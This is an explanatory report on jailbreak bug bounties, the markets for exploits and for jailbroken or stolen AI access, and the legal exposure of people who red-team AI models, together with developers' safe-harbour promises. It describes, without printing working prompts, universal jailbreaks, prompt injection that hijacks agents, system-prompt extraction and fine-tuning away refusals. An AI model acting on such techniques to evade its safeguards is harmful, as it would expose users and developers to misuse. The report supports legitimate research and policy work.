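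More recent evidence from Google, however, suggests that higher rewards bring in more reports of serious flaws. In July 2024 the company raised its rewards for the most severe flaws by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that it then received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced participants who shifted their attention to the better-paid flaws, and some from strong researchers new to the programme.

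The two results are compatible. Sridhar and Ng counted all valid reports, many of which come from people who would have been looking anyway. Finding a severe flaw takes weeks of work by someone who could be paid well elsewhere, so the size of the award is more likely to affect whether that person does it. The same applies to universal jailbreaks of the best-protected models. But the Google study looked at one company with an excellent reputation for paying, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of jailbreak bounties, which would be hard to do with so few known payments.

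### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a report that looks convincing, and a bounty gives people a reason to send it. The best-known example is curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) why the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January. The bounty had worked well for years and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

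If each report takes an hour to check, that change raises the time needed to find one real flaw from under seven hours to more than twenty. A small team of volunteers can't spare that much time. Removing the money gets rid of some bad reports but may also lose good ones, though the low elasticity Sridhar and Ng found suggests that the loss may be modest.

Companies with paid staff have mostly tightened their rules instead. Anthropic may reject AI-written theoretical reports without further investigation, and requires researchers to validate every vulnerability themselves. Piao and colleagues found two vendors with rules on researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose it. OpenAI's new bonuses reward reliable demonstrations, which save its engineers time. Anthropic's rule sensibly targets unverified claims rather than all AI-written reports, since models now find real vulnerabilities.

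Jailbreak bounties with a fixed test are better protected. If a participant claims that one prompt gets the model to answer five questions, the company can automatically run the prompt against all five and discard it if the model refuses. A person then needs to read only the remaining answers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests having a language model grade submissions, which could let companies open more programmes to the public. A person would still need to read reports about a new kind of flaw or one that depends on context.

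### Brokers and governments in the software market

Software security researchers have long had buyers other than bounty programs. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, described trying to sell two exploits. A US government agency agreed to pay $80,000 for one that worked against Linux systems, but eventually paid $50,000. The other, for Microsoft PowerPoint, lost its value when Microsoft patched the flaw before Miller could complete a sale. He had trouble finding buyers, had no way to know the market price, and couldn't show buyers an exploit without giving it away.

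Brokers have since made such sales easier. They buy exploits from researchers and sell them mainly to governments, which use them for spying and police work. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. In 2024 Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for comparable attacks on iPhones. Operation Zero, which sells to Russian companies and government agencies, advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones in 2023. These are advertised maximums, and the actual payments are secret.

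A government may pay far more than a vendor because it wants the flaw to stay open. The private exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted almost seven years on average, so a buyer could expect long use from one purchase. Vendors have responded to some extent. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million for attacks like those used by spyware companies, and bonuses can bring the total above $5 million. Researchers who sell to Apple also have less reason to worry that their work will be used to break into someone's phone.

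Criminals depend less on this expensive end of the market. A ransomware gang can make money from old flaws in machines that nobody has updated, such as those still exposed to Log4Shell.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to sell

A jailbreak of a hosted model is a worse product for a broker than a phone exploit. The developer can read the traffic, so each use risks exposing the technique, and a new classifier can make it worthless within days. The model itself will probably be gone in a year, which also limits how long a buyer can use the jailbreak. A jailbreak is also very easy to copy. Unlike a phone exploit, which is a complicated program that may stop working after an update, it may be a page of text that the buyer can post or resell the same evening.

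Intelligence agencies also have less use for a jailbreak than for a phone exploit. A phone exploit gives them access to a particular person's messages, while a jailbreak gives them help they may be able to get from their own experts or a model running on their own computers. The exception is prompt injection, which can make another person's AI agent hand over that person's files. That is much closer to what brokers already sell, and it is likely to become more valuable as people connect agents to their email and bank accounts. This may be one reason developers' public bounties pay for hijacked agents but not for jailbreaks.

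The cost of finding a jailbreak also limits its price, because a capable buyer has little reason to pay much more than that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 in FAR.AI's tests of July 2026. A jailbreak of either model should be worth very little on its own, although a buyer without the skill to find one might pay more. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was at least $14,000, so a jailbreak of those models could be worth selling. But a criminal would pay that much only for help that models that are cheaper to break can't give.

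### 0DIN, a buyer that isn't the developer

At least one legitimate organisation other than the developers buys jailbreaks. 0DIN, the bounty programme that Firefox maker Mozilla set up in 2024, accepts techniques that work on other companies' models. It catalogues every technique that has worked and tests new models against them. While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, 0DIN wrote that eleven techniques had worked on the model before the jailbreak that led to its suspension became public.

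The number is hard to interpret, because Anthropic classed all the reported jailbreaks as minor and 0DIN's score doesn't measure capability gain. Eleven jailbreaks that produce mildly restricted answers may matter less than one that produces a working exploit. Still, the catalogue can show whether old techniques keep working on new models across the industry, which no single developer's bounty can do.

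An independent buyer can also pay for a jailbreak that the developer excludes from its own programme, and it has no reason to play down the severity to protect a product. It can notice when three researchers have reported the same technique against three different models. But it can't fix the models, so its purchases protect the public only if the developers act on what it tells them. Its catalogue needs the same strong security as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

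### The trade in jailbroken and stolen access

Criminals pay for AI models that help with forbidden tasks. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied 212 such services offered on underground markets and identified eight underlying language models and 182 prompts that the services used to get past the safeguards of public APIs. Customers were mostly buying a convenient tool rather than a technique. Someone who wants phishing emails would rather pay for a working service than for a prompt that may stop working next week, and the operator can replace a blocked prompt without customers noticing.

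Stolen access is also sold. In February 2025 Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit named four alleged members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. When a jailbreaker uses someone else's account, the victim pays for the computing time and loses the account if the developer closes it.

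These cases are good evidence of a market for jailbroken access, but the evidence that people sell individual jailbreaks of leading models for large sums is much weaker. There is no equivalent of the brokers' public price lists, and advertisements on criminal forums don't establish that anyone bought the product or that it worked. Many sellers there cheat their customers. The 2024 study also predates the much stronger classifiers on models such as Fable 5. Those classifiers could have raised the price of a working jailbreak by making it scarce, or pushed criminals towards open-weight models.

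### Whether higher bounties would win findings over

Raising OpenAI's biology award from $50,000 to $500,000 would probably have little effect on people like Pliny the Liberator. They publish at once, which already forfeits any bounty they might have earned, and the award's secrecy terms would take away the publicity they evidently enjoy. Letting participants publish after a fix, as Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 does, might persuade more of them than a larger award would.

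Criminals who intend to use a jailbreak themselves are also hard to outbid, since collecting the money would mean drawing a company's attention. People willing to sell to criminals might take the award, but nothing stops them from selling the technique first and reporting it a week later. The developer would still benefit from the report, because it could block the technique and make it useless to the criminal buyer. It might also learn from its logs who had been using the technique.

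A higher award would probably have the largest effect on people who don't look for jailbreaks now because the expected pay is too low. Many have well-paid work in ordinary security. If Google's experience with severe flaws is a guide, a high enough award would bring some of them in, but the application process might keep the rest out. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends a practical entrance test for skilled applicants with no track record. Such a test would cost far less than a tenfold increase in the award and would reach people the current process rejects.

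Whether buying findings makes a model safer also depends on how many flaws the model has. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy software vulnerabilities at ten times any competing offer and have them fixed. Geer said this would work only if vulnerabilities were sparse, because removing a few from an almost endless supply leaves attackers with plenty. If the supply of jailbreaks is as endless as Google's staff suspect, paying high prices for minor ones would use up the budget without making attacks noticeably harder.

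Universal jailbreaks of well-defended models appear to be much rarer. The bounty programmes that Cunningham and colleagues describe produced five of them across several generations of classifiers. At ten times Anthropic's present maximum, those five would have cost $1.75 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. Higher bounties would no doubt have turned up more, but each would have given the company a technique to train against. Such bounties would be much harder to justify for a developer whose safeguards can be broken for under $300, since it would be paying for techniques that attackers could replace almost at once.

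## The legal risks of testing a model without permission

A researcher who joins a bounty programme has the company's permission to run tests within the programme's scope. Most outside researchers don't have this permission, so a company could accuse them of breaking a contract or of accessing its computers without authorisation. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, writes that independent AI evaluation lacks legal protection. She gives this as one reason many researchers don't report flaws, or report them to only one of the affected developers.

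### Breach of the terms of service

Anyone who opens an account with a hosted model accepts the developer's terms of service, which form a contract. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 prohibit users from bypassing safety measures, evading rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send in a given time) and extracting output automatically. Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaking a model to get harmful output unless the company has authorised it beforehand. The hospital engineer in the opening example found her jailbreak by accident, but under terms like these she probably broke the contract when she deliberately repeated the prompt.

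Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The usual remedy is damages for the company's loss, and twenty prompts cost a developer almost nothing. The company can also close the account, which is quicker and cheaper than suing. The risk is more serious if the company or a prosecutor argues that a user who broke the terms of service had no authority to use the company's computers at all.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after Van Buren

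The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law, makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* explains that the Act has civil as well as criminal penalties, so a company can sue under it. The company must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

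The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person exceeds it only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The user's reason for entering doesn't matter under this test, which the Court called "gates-up-or-down".

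The ruling helps jailbreakers, because a customer with a valid account is allowed to send prompts to the model. A developer could argue that its safeguards are closed gates and that a jailbreak gets past them. This argument is weak for most jailbreaks, since the model composes the forbidden answer on request rather than retrieving it from a restricted folder. It is much stronger if the prompt makes the model reveal another customer's files.

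In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., had considered this question in March 2020 in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge concluded that breaking such terms would not by itself be a crime under the CFAA. The ruling is the closest precedent for testing AI models, but other courts don't have to follow it.

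Companies can also withdraw permission. In 2016 a federal appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because it kept collecting users' data from Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position.

Defeating a CFAA claim doesn't end the contract claim either. In April 2022, the same appeals court doubted that hiQ Labs had broken the Act by copying public profiles from LinkedIn. But that November, the trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying the profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

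### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, which Legal News reprinted, sets several conditions. The person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer.

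Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that, under the policy, the department also will not prosecute most cases in which someone has merely exceeded contractual limits on access, such as by breaking terms of service. The policy's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites.

HackerOne (2025) told the White House that the research exception doesn't explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security. HackerOne sells such testing, but its reading of the text is fair. The engineer's jailbreak produced attack code, so it fits the definition more easily than a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would. The gap may matter little to someone who only sends prompts from an ordinary account, because the part of the policy on terms of service should protect them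 whatever they test for.

The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) doesn't affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company can still sue. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer crime laws, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress.

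### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Successful plaintiffs can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving a loss. If a court treated every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, a researcher who sent 10,000 of them could owe at least $2 million.

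Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and several academics asked the office to extend the proposed exemption to research into other harmful outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to stress the value of such research.

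Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing the exemption because she concluded that section 1201 was not hindering the research.

Perlmutter considered the three kinds of barrier that the petition's supporters had identified. She accepted that a login controls access, so breaking into an account could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using valid passwords in ways that broke the terms of service, and most federal trial courts don't consider that circumvention. Rate limits only require users to limit their own requests, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to space them out. She doubted that safeguards against harmful output control access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through them without any special key. A jailbreak is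 also a prompt, and she had no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other.

On this reasoning, an exemption would have achieved little, because developers could still close researchers' accounts. The academics who supported the exemption had themselves said that the risk of losing an account could be enough to deter researchers who also needed it for other work.

According to the Federal Register (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration agreed that section 1201 didn't apply to most of this research, but thought certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed the academics who said the law was discouraging their work, and supported an exemption. The Librarian followed Perlmutter's advice in October 2024 and urged Congress to consider the issue.

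The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal to grant an exemption as good news because the office concluded that common research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. The centre runs the Hacking Policy Council, so it has a reason to present the outcome favourably, but its interpretation is sound. An exemption would have given researchers a firm defence. Without one, they can cite Perlmutter's reasoning in court, but judges don't have to accept it, and she based it on limited evidence about hosted systems.

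The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October the office grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, and anything outside the ten classes will have to wait for the following round.

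In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) asked the U.S. Copyright Office to renew the exemption for security research. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue.

### Protection in Europe

The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing a system without right by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires each state to appoint a team to coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. NIS2's preamble encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers but doesn't oblige them to, so researchers' protection depends on national law.

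| | Belgium | Portugal | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024, replacing rules in force since February 2023 | Decree-Law 125/2025 of 4 December 2025, amending the cybercrime law | Computer Misuse Act 1990 |
| Protection for researchers | Yes, if they meet the conditions | Yes, if they meet the conditions | No specific defence in the 1990 Act |
| Reporting | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediately after discovery | No equivalent rule |
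| Other main conditions | No intent to harm, no more access than necessary, no publication without the national cybersecurity centre's consent | No gain beyond normal professional pay, no disruptive methods, deletion of data within ten days of a fix | Not applicable |

Belgium and Portugal offer researchers more protection than the US charging policy does because theirs is in legislation. However, both countries wrote their rules for vulnerabilities in computer systems. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which plausibly includes a jailbreak that produces attack code but probably not one that produces hate speech. Some AI research may also fail to meet the laws' conditions. A Portuguese researcher who spends a month trying to win a $35,000 prize may not be working for "normal" pay. A Belgian who publishes as soon as a chatbot gives bad advice about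 self-harm, as some evaluators would prefer to do, can't rely on the protection. Neither law prevents an American company from suing in an American court.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Security companies have campaigned for years to give researchers a legal defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for people who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Until Parliament changes the Act, British researchers depend on prosecutors deciding that prosecuting them isn't in the public interest.

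### Material that is illegal to hold

A good motive offers much less protection when the output itself is illegal, especially when it is child sexual abuse material. US federal law prohibits knowingly producing, receiving or possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that a viewer couldn't tell from photographs of a real child. A prosecutor must prove that the person knew what the image was, but not that they had a bad purpose, and the law has no exemption for safety research. Longpre and colleagues discuss these as strict-liability cases, meaning that intent doesn't matter, though the term is slightly loose because the prosecutor must prove knowledge.

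A narrow defence to possession covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. It could protect a researcher who comes across an image by accident, but not one who follows normal scientific practice by repeating the test a hundred times and saving the results.

Sending the evidence to a developer may also be a crime, since that means distributing it. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this. A researcher who encounters such an image should stop testing and contact the authorities without forwarding it.

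British law creates a similar problem. A person charged with possessing an indecent image of a child can defend themselves by showing a legitimate reason for having it, but that defence doesn't cover making one, and prompting a model to produce an image could well count as making it. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. This is a sensible way to allow testing while controlling the material, but it wouldn't protect researchers without authorisation.

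Text can also be illegal to keep. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a terrorist purpose. A tester who saves a model's working bomb instructions might commit this offence. Unlike the law on making indecent images, section 58 allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which can include academic research or journalism.

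### Export controls and shared findings

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 raised the question of whether researchers who share findings could break export rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing leaves the country.

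Most findings should be safe to share. The regulations generally exclude information available to the public without restriction, so a published paper is normally outside them. A success rate or a general account of a weakness is also unlikely to count as technology needed to build or run the model. Since 2022, the US controls on hacking technology have had an exception for reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. Regulators wrote that exception for software flaws, but it suggests they don't want to obstruct ordinary disclosure.

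The risk is higher if a researcher lets a foreign colleague send prompts to a restricted model through the researcher's account, because that gives the colleague the access the government has prohibited. Attack code that the model has written might also be subject to the controls on hacking tools. Because of the exclusion for public information, publishing a technical finding may be legally safer than sending it privately to one foreign expert, which is the opposite of what coordinated disclosure is meant to encourage. No court appears to have decided any of these questions as they apply to a jailbreak.

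### Lawsuits and threats so far

No court appears to have issued a reported judgment against anyone for jailbreaking a model in good faith. The closest lawsuits involve criminals or commercial rivals. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the group it later named Storm-2139 under both the CFAA and section 1201. That case concerns stolen credentials, so a ruling would have little bearing on researchers who use their own accounts.

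A case filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 is closer to ordinary prompting. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, accused its competitor Pathway Medical of posing as a medical professional and using prompts to extract the tool's confidential system prompt. The lawsuit included claims under trade secret law and the CFAA. Motive is irrelevant under the gates test of *Van Buren*, so if a court held that extracting a system prompt was unauthorised access, safety researchers would have reason to worry too, even though their motives are much better than a competitor's.

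A company may also describe prompting as hacking when the results could cost it a lot of money. In February 2024, while defending itself against a copyright suit by The New York Times, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI didn't bring a hacking claim.

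Most threats against individual researchers have concerned their accounts. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed the 0DIN bounty programme.

### Three worked cases

The hospital engineer typed her prompts by hand from her own account. She probably broke the terms of service, but the developer suffered almost no loss. She had permission to use the model, so a CFAA claim would probably fail, and the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that a claim under section 1201 would too. The Justice Department's policy should also protect her from federal prosecution, since she was investigating a security problem and reported it. It remains undecided whether a court would treat a model's safeguard as one of the gates in *Van Buren*.

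Her greatest risk comes from the attack code itself. She can test it on an isolated machine she owns, but running it against the hospital's network without permission would be unauthorised access in the ordinary sense, even though she works there.

Suppose a doctoral student writes a script that sends 50,000 prompts through 30 free accounts, some opened after the developer closed earlier ones. The student has probably broken the developer's terms on automation, rate limits and evading bans. Perlmutter thought section 1201 did not cover opening new accounts with valid credentials, though she added that this was not approval of the conduct. The *Sandvig* decision and the Justice Department's examples also help the student defend using invented names for the accounts.

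The main legal risk comes from the accounts opened after the ban, because of the Power Ventures decision. The $5,000 threshold might not protect the student. At two cents a prompt, the computing would cost the developer $1,000, and 40 hours of investigation at $100 an hour would bring the loss to $5,000. A student who receives a letter demanding that the tests stop should comply and ask for permission. No court appears to have decided whether automatically closing an account, without such a letter, is enough to make later access unauthorised.

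A third researcher downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing. The CFAA hardly matters here because the researcher is using their own computer. Evidence in the 2024 rulemaking indicated that independent evaluators focused on Meta's open models partly because no one could close their accounts. Perlmutter also doubted that a model's safety training counts as an access control, since fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken that training.

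The licence may still restrict what the researcher does. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates a list of prohibited uses, while the Apache licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss models is much less restrictive. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. If it doesn't, a developer could probably enforce its licence only as a contract.

Criminal laws about content apply in full, and a researcher working alone with an altered model can break them more easily. A hosted service may block an illegal image before the researcher sees it, but an automated test of a downloaded image model could save hundreds of illegal images to the researcher's own disk overnight, far more than the US defence allows.

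## Safe harbours: what developers promise researchers

Many of the legal risks of testing a model come from its developer, which can remove them by promising not to act against researchers. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue people for good-faith research and usually waives the terms of service that prohibit it. In a technical safe harbour, the developer promises not to suspend or close their accounts for the same research.

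The hospital engineer in the opening example mostly needs a technical safe harbour. A lawsuit over twenty prompts is unlikely, but the account monitors may well flag her. The doctoral student with 30 accounts needs both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The main legal risk came from opening new accounts after a ban, and a technical safe harbour might have prevented the ban.

### The 2024 proposal

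In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked the major developers to make both promises voluntarily. Several already offered a legal safe harbour, but mostly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. The proposal would extend it to research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation.

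Under the suggested wording, the company would not sue under section 1201 and would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA. It would waive conflicting terms of service for the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

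A technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a researcher and an attacker may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. Universities, non-profits or a public body could vouch for researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in independent research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could review account suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process and restore researchers' access. In early 2024, only three of the seven companies in the study, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, appeared to have any appeals process.

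Both promises depend on someone deciding whether the researcher acted in good faith. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a test for this. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, a company should not take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. The engineer would not have to prove her motives, because the company would need evidence of something she did, such as running the attack code against the hospital's network.

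### HackerOne's standard text

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) turned much of this into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies that use its platform can adopt. An adopter recognises good-faith AI research as authorised activity, agrees not to take legal action itself, and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The engineer would no longer breach those terms by deliberately repeating her prompt.

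The adopter also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. This is the vaguest commitment. In the 2024 wording, support meant only confirming the researcher's good faith, which would help in court but wouldn't cover legal fees.

The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds its customer service chatbot on another company's model. The bank can authorise tests of its chatbot, but it can't waive the model developer's terms. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot may therefore have the bank's permission but not the developer's.

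In its guide for customers, HackerOne adds that a company should not be the only judge of good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively, and researchers shouldn't have to accept particular terms before it applies. However, adopting the text doesn't add any systems to a programme's scope. HackerOne's description of the commitments also doesn't mention keeping accounts open, so the engineer could still lose her account even if she is safe from a lawsuit.

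No leading developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the text, and HackerOne named no adopters at launch. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour field was blank in the May 2026 record of its public bounty. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd instead.

HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research may show how quickly its AI version will spread. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022 and now switches it on by default for new programmes. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by pwnkit, a small project that builds AI testing tools, found it in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to an ordinary researcher (29%). Each customer has to opt in to the AI version, so it will probably spread more slowly unless a large developer sets an example.

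### The terms of six developers

Many AI vendors have written their own safe harbours. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Part of this gap exists because vendors that mention AI have fuller policies. In total, roughly 54 of the 168 policies they collected have a clause, or about one for every five of the 264 vendors. The count doesn't show what the clauses cover, and many may not extend to jailbreaks.

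The table shows the terms of six large developers, with dates because companies revise them often.

| Developer | Date of terms | Promise not to sue | Position on jailbreak research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Yes, if Anthropic alone judges that the research was in good faith | Outside the scope of the public security bounty; reports welcome by email |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Yes, for research that follows its policy | Promise extends to research on "model issues" |
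| Google | March 2024 | None recorded by Longpre and colleagues | AI reward programme of 2025 excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | March 2024 | Yes, at Meta's sole discretion | Promise limited to security research |
| Microsoft | 2024 | General safe harbour for bounties applies to its AI bounty | Depends on the scope of the bounty |
| xAI | August 2026 (acceptable use policy) | None in its security contact file, which expired in June 2026 | Banned without written consent; reports accepted by email |

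OpenAI had the broadest promise of the six. It widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, which is some evidence that companies will change these terms when researchers ask. The new wording was still somewhat unclear about which activities it protected.

Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, but it reserves the final decision. Its responsible disclosure policy of February 2025 excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models but invites people to email the company about jailbreaks. The policy leaves it unclear whether people who send those emails have any protection. Researchers who look for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 under the public programme of July 2026 are in a stronger position, because Anthropic invited everyone to look for them.

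xAI has the strictest terms. Its acceptable use policy of August 2026, in which the company calls itself SpaceXSI, bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting. Only members of an official red team or people with the company's written consent may get around its safeguards. An earlier version of the xAI policy asked only for the company's "official blessing". Yet the company also gives an address for reporting jailbreaks, so an outsider who uses it may be sending evidence of their own breach. Participants in xAI's security bounty take part at their own risk, and can recover at most $200 from the company if something goes wrong.

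These promises do not provide the protection that the 2024 proposal asked for. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for some evaluators. Developers can choose to sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Signatories agree to give enough independent external evaluators free access to these models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results.

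Evaluators keep this protection if they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The ban on technical retaliation is close to a technical safe harbour. But each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the protection seems meant for those it accepts. The hospital engineer, with her ordinary account, probably wouldn't qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

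### Does fear keep researchers away?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that fear of punishment deters good researchers who would have found real flaws. They say a promise not to punish this work would remove that fear and give abusers no benefit.

There is good evidence that researchers lose accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The company gave no warning or justification. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has blocked their credit card and email address.

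The evidence that fear stops research is weaker. The paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. It acknowledges that this sample leaves out people who decided against safety research altogether, so it may understate the problem. But the participants wanted these protections for their own work, and nobody counted the projects they had abandoned. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

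Research on social media gives some idea of how legal threats can deter researchers. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. However, X had already sued researchers, while no AI developer is known to have sued anyone for jailbreaking a model in good faith.

Fear hasn't stopped research on AI security and safety. Piao and colleagues drew on 359 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Fear may have more effect on what researchers choose to study. In 2024, most independent testing covered OpenAI's models and Meta's downloadable Llama. Some researchers also favoured mild attacks over dangerous ones, and text over more provocative images. If testing is still concentrated on the same models, other hosted models get less scrutiny than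 their use justifies.

In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentions researchers who worry that upsetting a developer could keep them from getting a job there later. A safe harbour can't do much about this worry, which is separate from the fear of lawsuits or losing account access.

### Would their research have found anything?

Nobody can list the flaws that people would have found if they hadn't been afraid to look, so the nearest evidence is what outsiders found anyway. Longpre and colleagues point to research showing that safeguards in released models could fail in languages with few speakers online, and that customers could remove safety training through a developer's own fine-tuning service. Developers could have found either problem themselves, but they released the models with both.

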